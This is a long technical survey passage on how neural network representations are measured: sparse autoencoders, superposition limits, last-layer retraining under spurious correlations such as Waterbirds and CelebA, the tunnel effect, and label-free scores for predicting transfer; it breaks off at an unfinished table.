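The result also depends on which images are in the library. On balanced images, B encodes the background but not the bird. If bird and background agree in 95% of the images, ranking them by B's background neuron gives an average precision of 0.93 for the bird, so B passes the test for a concept it doesn't contain. Natural photographs have many such correlations. A library, like a set of probes, can also only include concepts that someone thought to label.

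### Dictionaries learned from activations

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, learn the list of features from the activations, without labels. An SAE is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes one weight for each direction and sets most of the weights to zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its weight and adds up the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original vector. People then inspect the inputs that activate each direction and often find that they have something in common, such as mentioning food.

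The user sets the number of features in the dictionary before training, so that number does not measure the richness of the representation. The user also controls, directly or through a penalty, how many features are active for each input. If we train SAEs of sizes 512 and 131,072 on the same activations, the second dictionary has 256 times as many entries, but the representation is no richer. The number of entries that are ever active, or that people can interpret, still depends on the chosen size.

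An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add information, but it could make the information easier to use. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Their main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a probe on them. They compared these probes with methods including logistic regression on the original activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

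To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a user who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When SAE probes were added to the options, this user chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average with few training examples or unbalanced classes, and with mislabelled examples they did no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language, logistic regression on the original activations generalised better than SAE probes.

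Probe accuracy depended little on SAE size, which ranged from about 16,000 to about a million features, so the larger SAEs didn't provide noticeably more usable information for these tasks. Accuracy did improve when more features were active per input. In two of the tasks with changed inputs, it also improved when a language model read descriptions of the eight chosen features and removed those that seemed irrelevant. Readable features can therefore help people find spurious ones, even if they don't improve the average probe.

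### How many features fit into a layer

Dictionaries can be larger than the layer they describe because a layer can store more features than it has neurons. This is known as superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove how far it can go if a linear probe must be able to read every feature. Their setting has three assumptions:

- The activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, f = Az, where z lists the values of m features and the matrix A has one column for each feature and one row for each of the d neurons.
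- At most k features are active for any input, with values between −1 and 1.
- Each feature has a linear probe whose error is below ε for every such input, including the worst combination of active features.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and that at least (k² / log k) × log(m/k) are necessary, up to a constant factor, when m is large compared with k³/ε². For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Doubling the number of features active at once requires roughly four times as many neurons.

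The proof that this many neurons are enough uses random directions, which are nearly at right angles in high dimensions. A probe along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. If each contributes less than ε/k, then k of them contribute less than ε in total. For example, 10,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions have typical overlaps of about 0.02, but the largest overlap is about 0.12. This guarantees an error below 0.5 only if no more than about four features are active. Far more could be active with typical overlaps, which are smaller and partly cancel out.

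Nonlinear decoding needs fewer neurons. Classical results show that a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover all the features exactly. A network can therefore store features that no linear probe can read accurately, and refitting a linear head wouldn't make them available. Adding a constant to each probe's output and then applying a nonlinear function wouldn't help much either, according to Garg and colleagues. These limits concern what is possible, not how many features a trained network stores.

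Real features are also correlated, which changes how they can share neurons. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Related words got similar directions, and this overlap let the presence of "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". A linear decoder could recover more features than there were neurons, even without sparsity.

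That kind of storage fails when bird and background are no longer correlated. A count based on linear probes could include both features for B on data where bird and background agree 95% of the time, but it would fall to one for the same network on balanced data.

### Testing whether features are atomic

A dictionary would give a meaningful count if its entries were the network's own building blocks and not products of the chosen dictionary size. There is reason to doubt that they are, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different features, and a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile these findings with a fixed set of "atomic" features.

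They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, with nonnegative weights, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different vectors. They prove that if the inputs also cover enough combinations of features, no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K directions, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some inputs. In this sense the atomic dictionary is the most concise, so counting its entries would not be arbitrary.

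M is unknown and probably far larger than the size of any SAE, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result for dictionaries that are too small. If the user sets the number of active features suitably, and no feature appears only together with another, a well-trained SAE recovers the most common atomic features first. It is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, where m is the size of the SAE. This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, it covers a number of features proportional to √m, though simulated SAEs recovered many more.

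They tested three predictions of the theory with SAEs of nine sizes, trained on vectors that two large embedding models produced for 90 million texts:

- Common features should persist as SAEs grow. About 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
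- Large SAEs should recover broad and narrow features together. For geographical categories, biological species and the first letters of words, recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes.

Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones, as the theory predicts. This happened only when the smaller SAEs had fewer active features per input, so feature splitting may largely result from allowing too few active features.

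These results are evidence that SAE features are less arbitrary than many researchers thought. They don't establish that atomic features exist, since common topics might produce similar directions in any sparse dictionary, and 30% of the directions had no match in at least one larger SAE. They also don't give a total number of features, because the number recovered was still growing at the largest SAE size.

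Data with spurious correlations can fail the condition that features must also appear separately. If two features always occur together, no dictionary can separate them, and if they nearly always do, a small SAE can save space by giving them one shared direction. Peng and colleagues found mixed directions of this kind, including one in an SAE of size 4,096 that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE represented these three meanings separately. An SAE trained on the Waterbirds training images might likewise merge waterbirds and water into one feature, while probes fitted on balanced data would detect two.

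## Recovering core features after training on spurious correlations

A classifier may mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds because its representation lacks the core feature or because its head gives that feature too little weight. Last-layer retraining distinguishes these causes by refitting the head on group-balanced data. Networks that fail badly on small groups often still represent the core feature well. But much of that feature can come from pretraining, and it may be largely missing if the spurious feature predicted the training labels perfectly.

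### Retraining the head, step by step

The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the original training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head, freeze the extractor and run held-out images through it.
3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping every held-out image from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each other group.
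4. Rescale each entry of the vectors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this set.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Choose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on part of the held-out data.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, average the weights and measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

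The rescaling in step 4 keeps the penalty from disfavoring weak features, such as the bird feature in the earlier representation A = (s, s, s, 0.1c).

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

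| Dataset | Average, original head | Worst group, original head | Average, new head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

The last column measures how decodable the core feature is in the group where it is hardest to decode. This is a lower bound, because a better-fitted head might decode the feature more accurately from the same vectors. The rise from the third column shows how much of the failure was due to the old head. Average accuracy falls because it weights the groups by their share of the training set, where the spurious feature helps.

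When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%. Since the balanced images alone were not enough to teach the model to recognise birds reliably, the new head must depend on features that the extractor already had.

### Birds without backgrounds

A second test changes the images instead of the head. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

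| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Agree 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always agree | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land classified birds almost perfectly when the backgrounds were removed. The result was similar when the background was the label and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained on images in which the two always matched scored 36.1% on ordinary test images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

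Not every failure should be attributed to a learned spurious correlation. In the last row of the table, a network trained on birds without backgrounds, which could not have learned one, did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained on the standard data. Unfamiliar backgrounds evidently can cause errors too.

The network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Replacing the background with grey therefore leaves only the bird's contribution, which can decide the answer even if it is small. This test shows that the head gives the bird some weight in the right direction, but not that this weight is enough to overcome a misleading background.

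### Networks with a worst-group accuracy of zero

Both Waterbirds experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For a harder case, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on "Dominoes", images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder picture. The bottom picture determined the label and was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks used only that digit and scored 0% on the worst group.

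Refitting the head still gave high worst-group accuracy for the 7s and 9s (99%) and for the clothes. On a five-class dataset of coloured digits, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3% when colour had always matched the class in training, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without that correlation. When colour had matched the class 95% of the time, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%.

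These recoveries alone do not show that training on the label taught the networks the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted heads to classify the lower pictures. Although these networks had never seen a 7, a coat or a car, they reached 92.5% accuracy for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. When the top digit always matched the label, training on the full images gave a clearly better result only for the 7s and 9s, so general-purpose edge and shape detectors could account for the accuracy recovered on clothes and vehicles. When the top digit matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, the networks trained on the full images did better in all three cases, so a few exceptions were enough to teach them something about the core feature.

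*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) measured more closely what is lost when the spurious cue is perfect. The images again combined handwritten digits with photographs, but there were four classes. One digit always accompanied cars and cats, and another always accompanied trucks and dogs. A network that used the digit only had to tell vehicles from animals to identify the class.

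| Network | Accuracy on four classes | Accuracy on vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits, original head | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Same network, new head | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on the photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

The first network took nearly every dog next to the cats' digit for a cat. Its 49.2% is what one would expect if it always trusted the digit, because the test images paired digits and photographs freely and so the digit was right about half the time. The new head closed about half the gap to the network trained on photographs alone. (These are average accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies above.)

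The network had kept the distinction that training required, between vehicles and animals, almost intact. It lacked much of the information that the digit made unnecessary, such as how cars differ from trucks. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, in which the harder of two equally predictive features became less decodable. Du suggests that intermediate layers lose the information, but comparing heads can't show whether the network discarded it or never learned it.

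### Why exceptions matter

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) explain why a perfect cue is so much worse than a nearly perfect one. They gave small networks lists of +1s and −1s and defined each feature as a parity, the product of certain entries. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries, the spurious feature was the product of four, and the two agreed with probability λ. Networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or λ was higher.

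Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and predicts its label with the correct confidence, λ. Examples in which the features agree then produce an average error signal proportional to 1 − λ. The exceptions produce a larger signal, proportional to λ, but make up only a share 1 − λ of the data. Adding these contributions gives 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 for a network without the spurious feature. The gradient that teaches the core feature is therefore multiplied by

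4λ(1 − λ)

This factor is 0.36 for λ = 0.9, 0.19 for λ = 0.95, 0.04 for λ = 0.99 and zero for λ = 1. With unlimited new data, networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but a finite training set has few exceptions to the spurious correlation, and a network can memorise them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise proves, for a different simplified model, that a frequent and strong spurious feature dominates early learning.

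At high values of λ, the spurious feature stayed decodable and kept large weights in the head long after the network had learned the core feature, but at about λ = 0.6 it faded. The persistence at high λ may explain why refitting the head can help even after a network has finished learning both features.

### Standard training and group-robust training

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to test whether methods designed for robustness produce better representations. Their six datasets were the four above, satellite images classified by land use, and chest X-rays classified by whether the patient has a collapsed lung. In the satellite images, the groups are world regions. In the X-rays, the spurious feature is a chest drain, which treats the condition.

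Group DRO, the strongest method they compared, uses group labels during training to minimise the worst group's loss. On Waterbirds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. Refitting both heads changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. No robust training method improved the retrained score by more than one or two points over standard training on any dataset.

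The difference on Waterbirds was therefore almost entirely in the head. Retraining improved the best group DRO runs only on the satellite images, where the held-out images also came from later years than the training images. Group DRO had apparently found a nearly optimal head by itself.

Other training choices also affected the original head and the representation differently. Early stopping helped several robust methods before retraining but made little difference afterwards. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. The worst-group accuracy of the original heads is therefore a poor way to choose the network with the best representation.

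Izmailov and colleagues next varied the architecture and pretraining, using 78 networks each for Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each for the satellite images and X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy on the training distribution. The relationship was less regular before retraining, when many networks on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% although their average accuracies differed.

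The relationship makes sense if the spurious feature does not always predict the label. A network can then get the exceptions right only by memorising them or by using other features, and memorising does not help on new images. But the networks also differed in their pretraining data, which can raise both scores. The best result on Waterbirds, 97.2%, came from a large ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000-class version. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

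### What pretraining supplied

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted heads on a ResNet-50 that had only been pretrained and on one trained from scratch, because a high score after retraining does not show that the core feature survived training on misleading data, or that the network learned it from that data. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting the head.

| Extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
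|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained from scratch on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the core features came from pretraining. Training on the dataset raised the score by only about four points, and without pretraining the score was little better than guessing. The training set of 4,795 images is probably too small to learn bird features from scratch. CelebA has more than 160,000 training images, and the network learned much more about hair colour from them than it had from ImageNet.

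On Waterbirds, refitting the head of a network trained without the minority groups raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%, only about a point more than the pretrained extractor achieves. Training on a perfect correlation didn't destroy the bird features, but the network may have learned hardly any new ones. On CelebA, refitting the head gave 89.0%, far above the 73.1% achieved with the pretrained extractor. But the minority group missing from CelebA was blond men, so the network still had to distinguish blond women from other women, which it couldn't do using gender.

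With larger pretraining sets, training on Waterbirds contributes even less. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on the 22,000-class ImageNet, without fine-tuning on 1,000 classes, scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are among those 22,000 classes. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a primary test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Most research on this subject relies on the dataset, but its high retrained scores are weak evidence about what training on spurious correlations does to a representation. Results from CelebA and from small networks trained from scratch are better evidence.

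### When the labels are noisy

Training can also leave a representation worse than it was after pretraining. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that this depends on which feature matches the label more reliably. In their terms, core noise is the mismatch between the label and the core feature, and spurious noise is the mismatch between the label and the spurious feature. Waterbirds has 5% spurious noise and no deliberately added core noise, so it favours the core feature.

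Their theory concerns a linear network with two layers, and its simplest case is a representation consisting of a single number. Let u be the core signal, v the spurious signal, and η_core and η_spu the standard deviations of their noise. Training produces a multiple of αu + (1 − α)v, where

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

If u has variance 1, η_core is 0.5 and η_spu is 1, then α = 0.8. When the spurious correlation breaks, v becomes pure noise with standard deviation η_spu. A new head can only rescale the mixture, so it scales the noise and the signal together. The head's best output then explains 94% of the variance of u. If we swap the two noise levels, α falls to 0.2 and the explained variance falls to 20%.

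A real representation has many entries, and a head can cancel the spurious signal if different entries mix the core and spurious signals in different proportions. Even so, the error depends on noise in the same way in the general theorems, which assume more than one entry but fewer than the input has. The error after long training is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error if core noise is lower than spurious noise, but it can be much larger if core noise is higher.

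Ye and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the training and retraining data while keeping the test labels correct. They measured how much more accurate the trained network was than the pretrained network after both were retrained. On images combining digits and photographs, the difference ranged from +6.7 to −12 points. On Waterbirds, the worst-group difference was +1.8 points without core noise, negative at 6% noise, and −5.5 at 10%. On CelebA, it fell from +2.5 to +0.5.

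Ye and colleagues froze the main directions of the pretrained representation as a quarter of the final features and trained the rest. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for standard training. The pretrained network held useful information that standard training removed.

This limit matters in practice because people label real data by judgement. The diagnosis recorded for a scan can be wrong, yet a hospital's marker in the corner of the scan may match it almost perfectly.

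### Skin lesions and mixed neurons

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed coloured patches stuck to the skin, while none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create balanced validation and test sets.

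| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they measure both figures on the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without patches became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

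The patches also don't seem to have caused the original head's errors. The head missed about the same share of malignant lesions with patches as without, whereas it should have missed far more of those with patches if it had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and fitting a head on equal numbers makes it predict "malignant" more often. On images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the apparent recovery there may therefore come from balancing the classes.

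After retraining, the scores on both groups with patches were very high, possibly because the head had learned another shortcut. All the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real, so a head that could tell pasted patches from real ones could separate the two groups.

Le and colleagues used activation maps to see which part of an image each neuron responded to. Some neurons responded to the lesion and some to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present, and the new head still used some of these neurons. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset are not conclusive.

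Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this mixing, again on images made of a digit and a photograph. They swapped either the photograph or the digit for one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect with the original head, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation. Refitting the head thus removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

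Chew and Wang trace the problem to average pooling, the step just before the penultimate representation in many convolutional networks. A channel may respond to the photograph in one place and the digit in another, and pooling averages these responses into one number. When they replaced the average with a weighting of locations trained with the head on balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

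Qiu and colleagues concluded instead that core and spurious features occupy largely separate neurons and that retraining works by reducing the weights on the spurious ones. Their evidence is clearest in the networks trained on parities, where they could read each neuron's input weights. For image networks, they fitted one head to each feature and found that few neurons had large weights in both heads. This doesn't rule out neurons that mix the two features, since each head's large weights could be on the least mixed neurons available.

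Neurons that mix features do not by themselves prevent recovery, because a head can combine them to isolate one feature. Retraining can fail to find such combinations if the balanced set is small or the penalty favours using few neurons. In Le and colleagues' experiment on the skin images, DFR set 96% of the weights to zero. The intervention results are more informative than the activation maps because they measure what the complete head relies on after retraining.

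### Earlier layers

A low score after retraining means that a linear head cannot recover the feature from the penultimate layer, but the feature may still be available in an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks, fitted a linear probe at each layer and compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate one. Their first comparison used plenty of probe data from the shifted distribution.

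| Data | Gain for ResNets, in points | Gain for vision transformers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| CelebA with several spurious features | 6.3 | – |

The two middle rows cover image corruption, so only the first and last concern broken spurious correlations. The gains for ResNets persisted when Uselis and Oh controlled for the number of entries in each layer. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the penultimate layer scored 93.9% with balanced probe data, and the layer before it scored 94.0%.

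The difference was much larger when the probes were fitted only to training-distribution data. Using the best earlier layer then raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, at least, the penultimate layer contained the core feature in usable form, but a head fitted to correlated data did not use it well. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layers specialise in the training examples, perhaps because they memorise the exceptions. In the penultimate layer, new images from the minority groups lay unusually far from the training images of the same groups.

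They chose the best layer using validation data from the shifted distribution, so even this version required some information about the shift. Still, retraining at the penultimate layer can make a network appear to have lost a feature that an earlier layer would supply. Whether changes in effective rank across layers help to find the right layer is a separate question.

### Balance in the retraining data

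Some studies found that refitting the head on held-out data helped even when that data had the same group imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first hypothesized that training squeezes the vectors of each class towards a single point dominated by the large groups. Held-out images would remain spread out, and a head fitted to them would find a fairer boundary with the widest gap between classes.

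The measurements did not support this. The squeezing did not occur even after three times the usual training, and the new heads were still far from the widest-gap solution after ten times the usual steps. Another experiment varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. Its results closely followed those of networks trained from scratch on data with the same balance as the held-out set.

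Methods that appear to work without group labels often make the groups more balanced indirectly. One gives more weight to held-out examples that the original model gets wrong, and these come disproportionately from the minority groups. Another balances only the classes, and its reported success on Waterbirds came partly from using the validation set, where the groups are more balanced than in training.

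Uselis and Oh found that refitting the head on the training data itself did improve results on Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose their settings on shifted validation data, so this may not contradict Hill and colleagues. Either way, the score after retraining depends on the balance of the data used to retrain the head as well as on the representation.

### The circularity

High worst-group accuracy after retraining can show that a network has become robust, but not why. It is also the usual evidence that the network's representation contains the core feature, so citing that feature to explain the robustness is circular without independent evidence.

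A successful repair also does not show that a representation is rich. The representation (c, c, c), for example, gives perfect worst-group accuracy but contains only the type of bird. If a network relied on the background before retraining and recognises birds afterwards, we can infer that it represents at least those two features, but not how many others it represents.

The measurement also requires someone to know the spurious feature and label enough examples to build a balanced set, and the problem was hard because this information was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods use group labels too, at least to choose their settings, and that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model. This is a good defence of DFR as a way to repair a network, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know the spurious feature and wants to find out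 whether the network can be repaired. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski called retraining on the target domain "cheating" in the related problem of generalising to entirely unseen domains.

Some of the evidence avoids this circularity. The original head can be tested on images with the background removed, without fitting anything to balanced data. Swapping parts of an image measures how much the model relies on them, separately from its accuracy. Comparing the scores of retrained heads before and after the network is trained on the dataset shows what that training added or removed, though this comparison still needs group labels.

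A measurement meant to predict robustness must use only data available before the correlation breaks. Ordinary accuracy on the training distribution qualifies, and Izmailov and colleagues found that, on three of their four image datasets, it tracked worst-group accuracy after retraining. A diversity score is therefore useful for choosing a network to repair only if it improves on predictions made from ordinary accuracy alone.

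## Whether label-free scores predict robustness

Among similarly trained networks, some diversity scores predict transfer to new classes better than accuracy does. On corrupted images, ordinary accuracy is the better predictor. For broken spurious correlations, none of the studies cited here reports how effective rank relates to worst-group accuracy across models. ("Label-free" means here that a score needs no labels for groups or spurious features. Some of the scores below do use the class labels that a classifier's training data already have.)

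### From a high score to a robust network

Anyone who takes a high diversity score as a sign of robustness relies on three premises:

1. A network with a higher score represents more features.
2. The feature needed after the shift is among them.
3. The final classifier relies on that feature.

Earlier examples show that each of these links can fail. Adding noise to a network's activations raises its participation ratio without adding a useful feature. The representation C = (s, n₁, …, n₆₃) has an effective rank of 64 but contains no information about the type of bird. On Waterbirds, refitting the head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, so the original head had made poor use of a feature already in the representation.

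How much each premise matters depends on the shift:

| Shift | Features needed afterwards | Data that set the head's weights |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | those that distinguish the new classes | labelled examples of the new classes |
| Corrupted images | those that distinguish the old classes and survive the corruption | original training data |
| Broken spurious correlation, original head | the core feature | original training data |
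| Broken spurious correlation, refitted head | the core feature | group-balanced data |

A diversity score has the best chance of predicting robustness when the test uses new classes. The experimenter fits a new head, so it doesn't matter how the old one weighted the features. Telling a hundred new kinds of object apart also draws on many features, so a network with more features is more likely to have some that help. When a spurious correlation breaks, however, the network needs one particular feature, and having many others doesn't make up for lacking it.

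### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that rank and transfer to new classes fall together in the late layers of a network. They trained fully connected networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, fitted a linear probe to every layer, and measured each layer's numerical rank, here the number of directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest.

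In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh of 19 layers reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. Accuracy changed little after that, but the numerical rank of the representations fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call these later layers the tunnel. Inside it, the vectors of each class move closer together and the centres of the classes move apart.

They then fitted probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100 to the same layers. In most experiments, accuracy on these new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse. In the deeper layers of VGG-19, the rank fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there.

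These experiments compare layers within a network, and layers differ in many ways besides rank. Someone choosing a pretrained model needs to compare the penultimate layers of different networks, which is a different comparison.

Harun and colleagues tested how general the tunnel is, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They measured how much of the best layer's accuracy on new classes is left at the penultimate layer:

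accuracy retained = 100 × (accuracy at the penultimate layer / accuracy at the best layer)

Thirty-nine of the networks retained less than 80% on average over eight datasets, and only four retained at least 95%. Networks trained on CIFAR always had a tunnel, but other training data could weaken or remove it. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. The number of training classes mattered most. Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to each class had much less effect. The tunnel was stronger in deeper networks. An 11-layer version of VGG retained 89%, and a 17-layer version retained 69%.

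Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Most work on Waterbirds and CelebA starts from ImageNet networks, so results from small CIFAR images may not apply to it. A drop in rank might still help find earlier layers that sometimes preserve a core feature better than the penultimate layer does, but this is untested. Harun and colleagues note that the tunnel effect had not yet been studied on biased datasets.

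### Which scores predict transfer between networks

Chou and colleagues (2026) compared whole networks. They trained ResNets, VGGs, a MobileNet, an EfficientNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10. For each combination of network and optimiser, they tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, with three random seeds each. All the networks correctly classified over 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images.

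They then froze the networks and fitted probes for the classes of CIFAR-100 and, in some experiments, ImageNet. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ markedly on the new classes. The table shows how well scores computed on CIFAR-10 predicted these differences.

| Score | Relation to accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | weak and inconsistent |
| Sparsity, covariances, distances and angles between vectors | weak and inconsistent |
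| Confidence and entropy of the network's outputs | weaker or less consistent than the geometric scores below |
| Neural collapse (spread within classes relative to spread between them) | weaker or less consistent than the geometric scores below |
| Numerical rank | good in most settings, with exceptions such as VGG-19 trained with plain gradient descent |
| Participation ratio | strong in every architecture |
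| Effective dimension and effective utility | strong in every architecture |

Chou and colleagues computed numerical rank and participation ratio separately for each class and averaged the results, whereas the spectral scores described earlier pool all inputs. A class scores high if its images differ in many directions. A later task, such as naming dog breeds, may need those differences.

The results hold only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well, since untrained networks score high too but transfer poorly.

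The images used to compute the score also matter. In 2025, Chou and colleagues studied why transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 collapses when training is too rich. They controlled richness with a scale factor that makes the inner layers learn faster relative to the head. The collapse came with a larger radius for the CIFAR-100 classes in VGG-11, but with a higher dimension in ResNet-18. High dimension was a bad sign there because they measured it on the new classes, which are harder to separate if each varies in many directions. In the 2026 sweep, they measured it on the old classes, where high dimension was a good sign.

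### Choosing between published ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues next used effective dimension and utility to choose between two sets of trained weights for the same architecture. PyTorch, a software library, offers two such sets for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues favoured a set if both its effective dimension and its utility on ImageNet images were higher by more than the sum of the standard errors. Otherwise they favoured neither. They then fitted probes on nine other datasets to see which weights transferred better.

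In one small RegNet, a type of convolutional network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. Probe accuracy fell from 54.0% to 40.5% for car models and from 40.4% to 23.0% for aircraft.

The published results give a verdict for 14 architectures, which makes 126 comparisons over the nine datasets. The rule favoured the better weights in 92 of them, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it seems to include the architectures without a verdict. The next table uses the same 126 comparisons for every method, one of which was a tie.

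| Networks | Comparisons | Geometric rule right | Newer weights (higher ImageNet accuracy) better | Older weights better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
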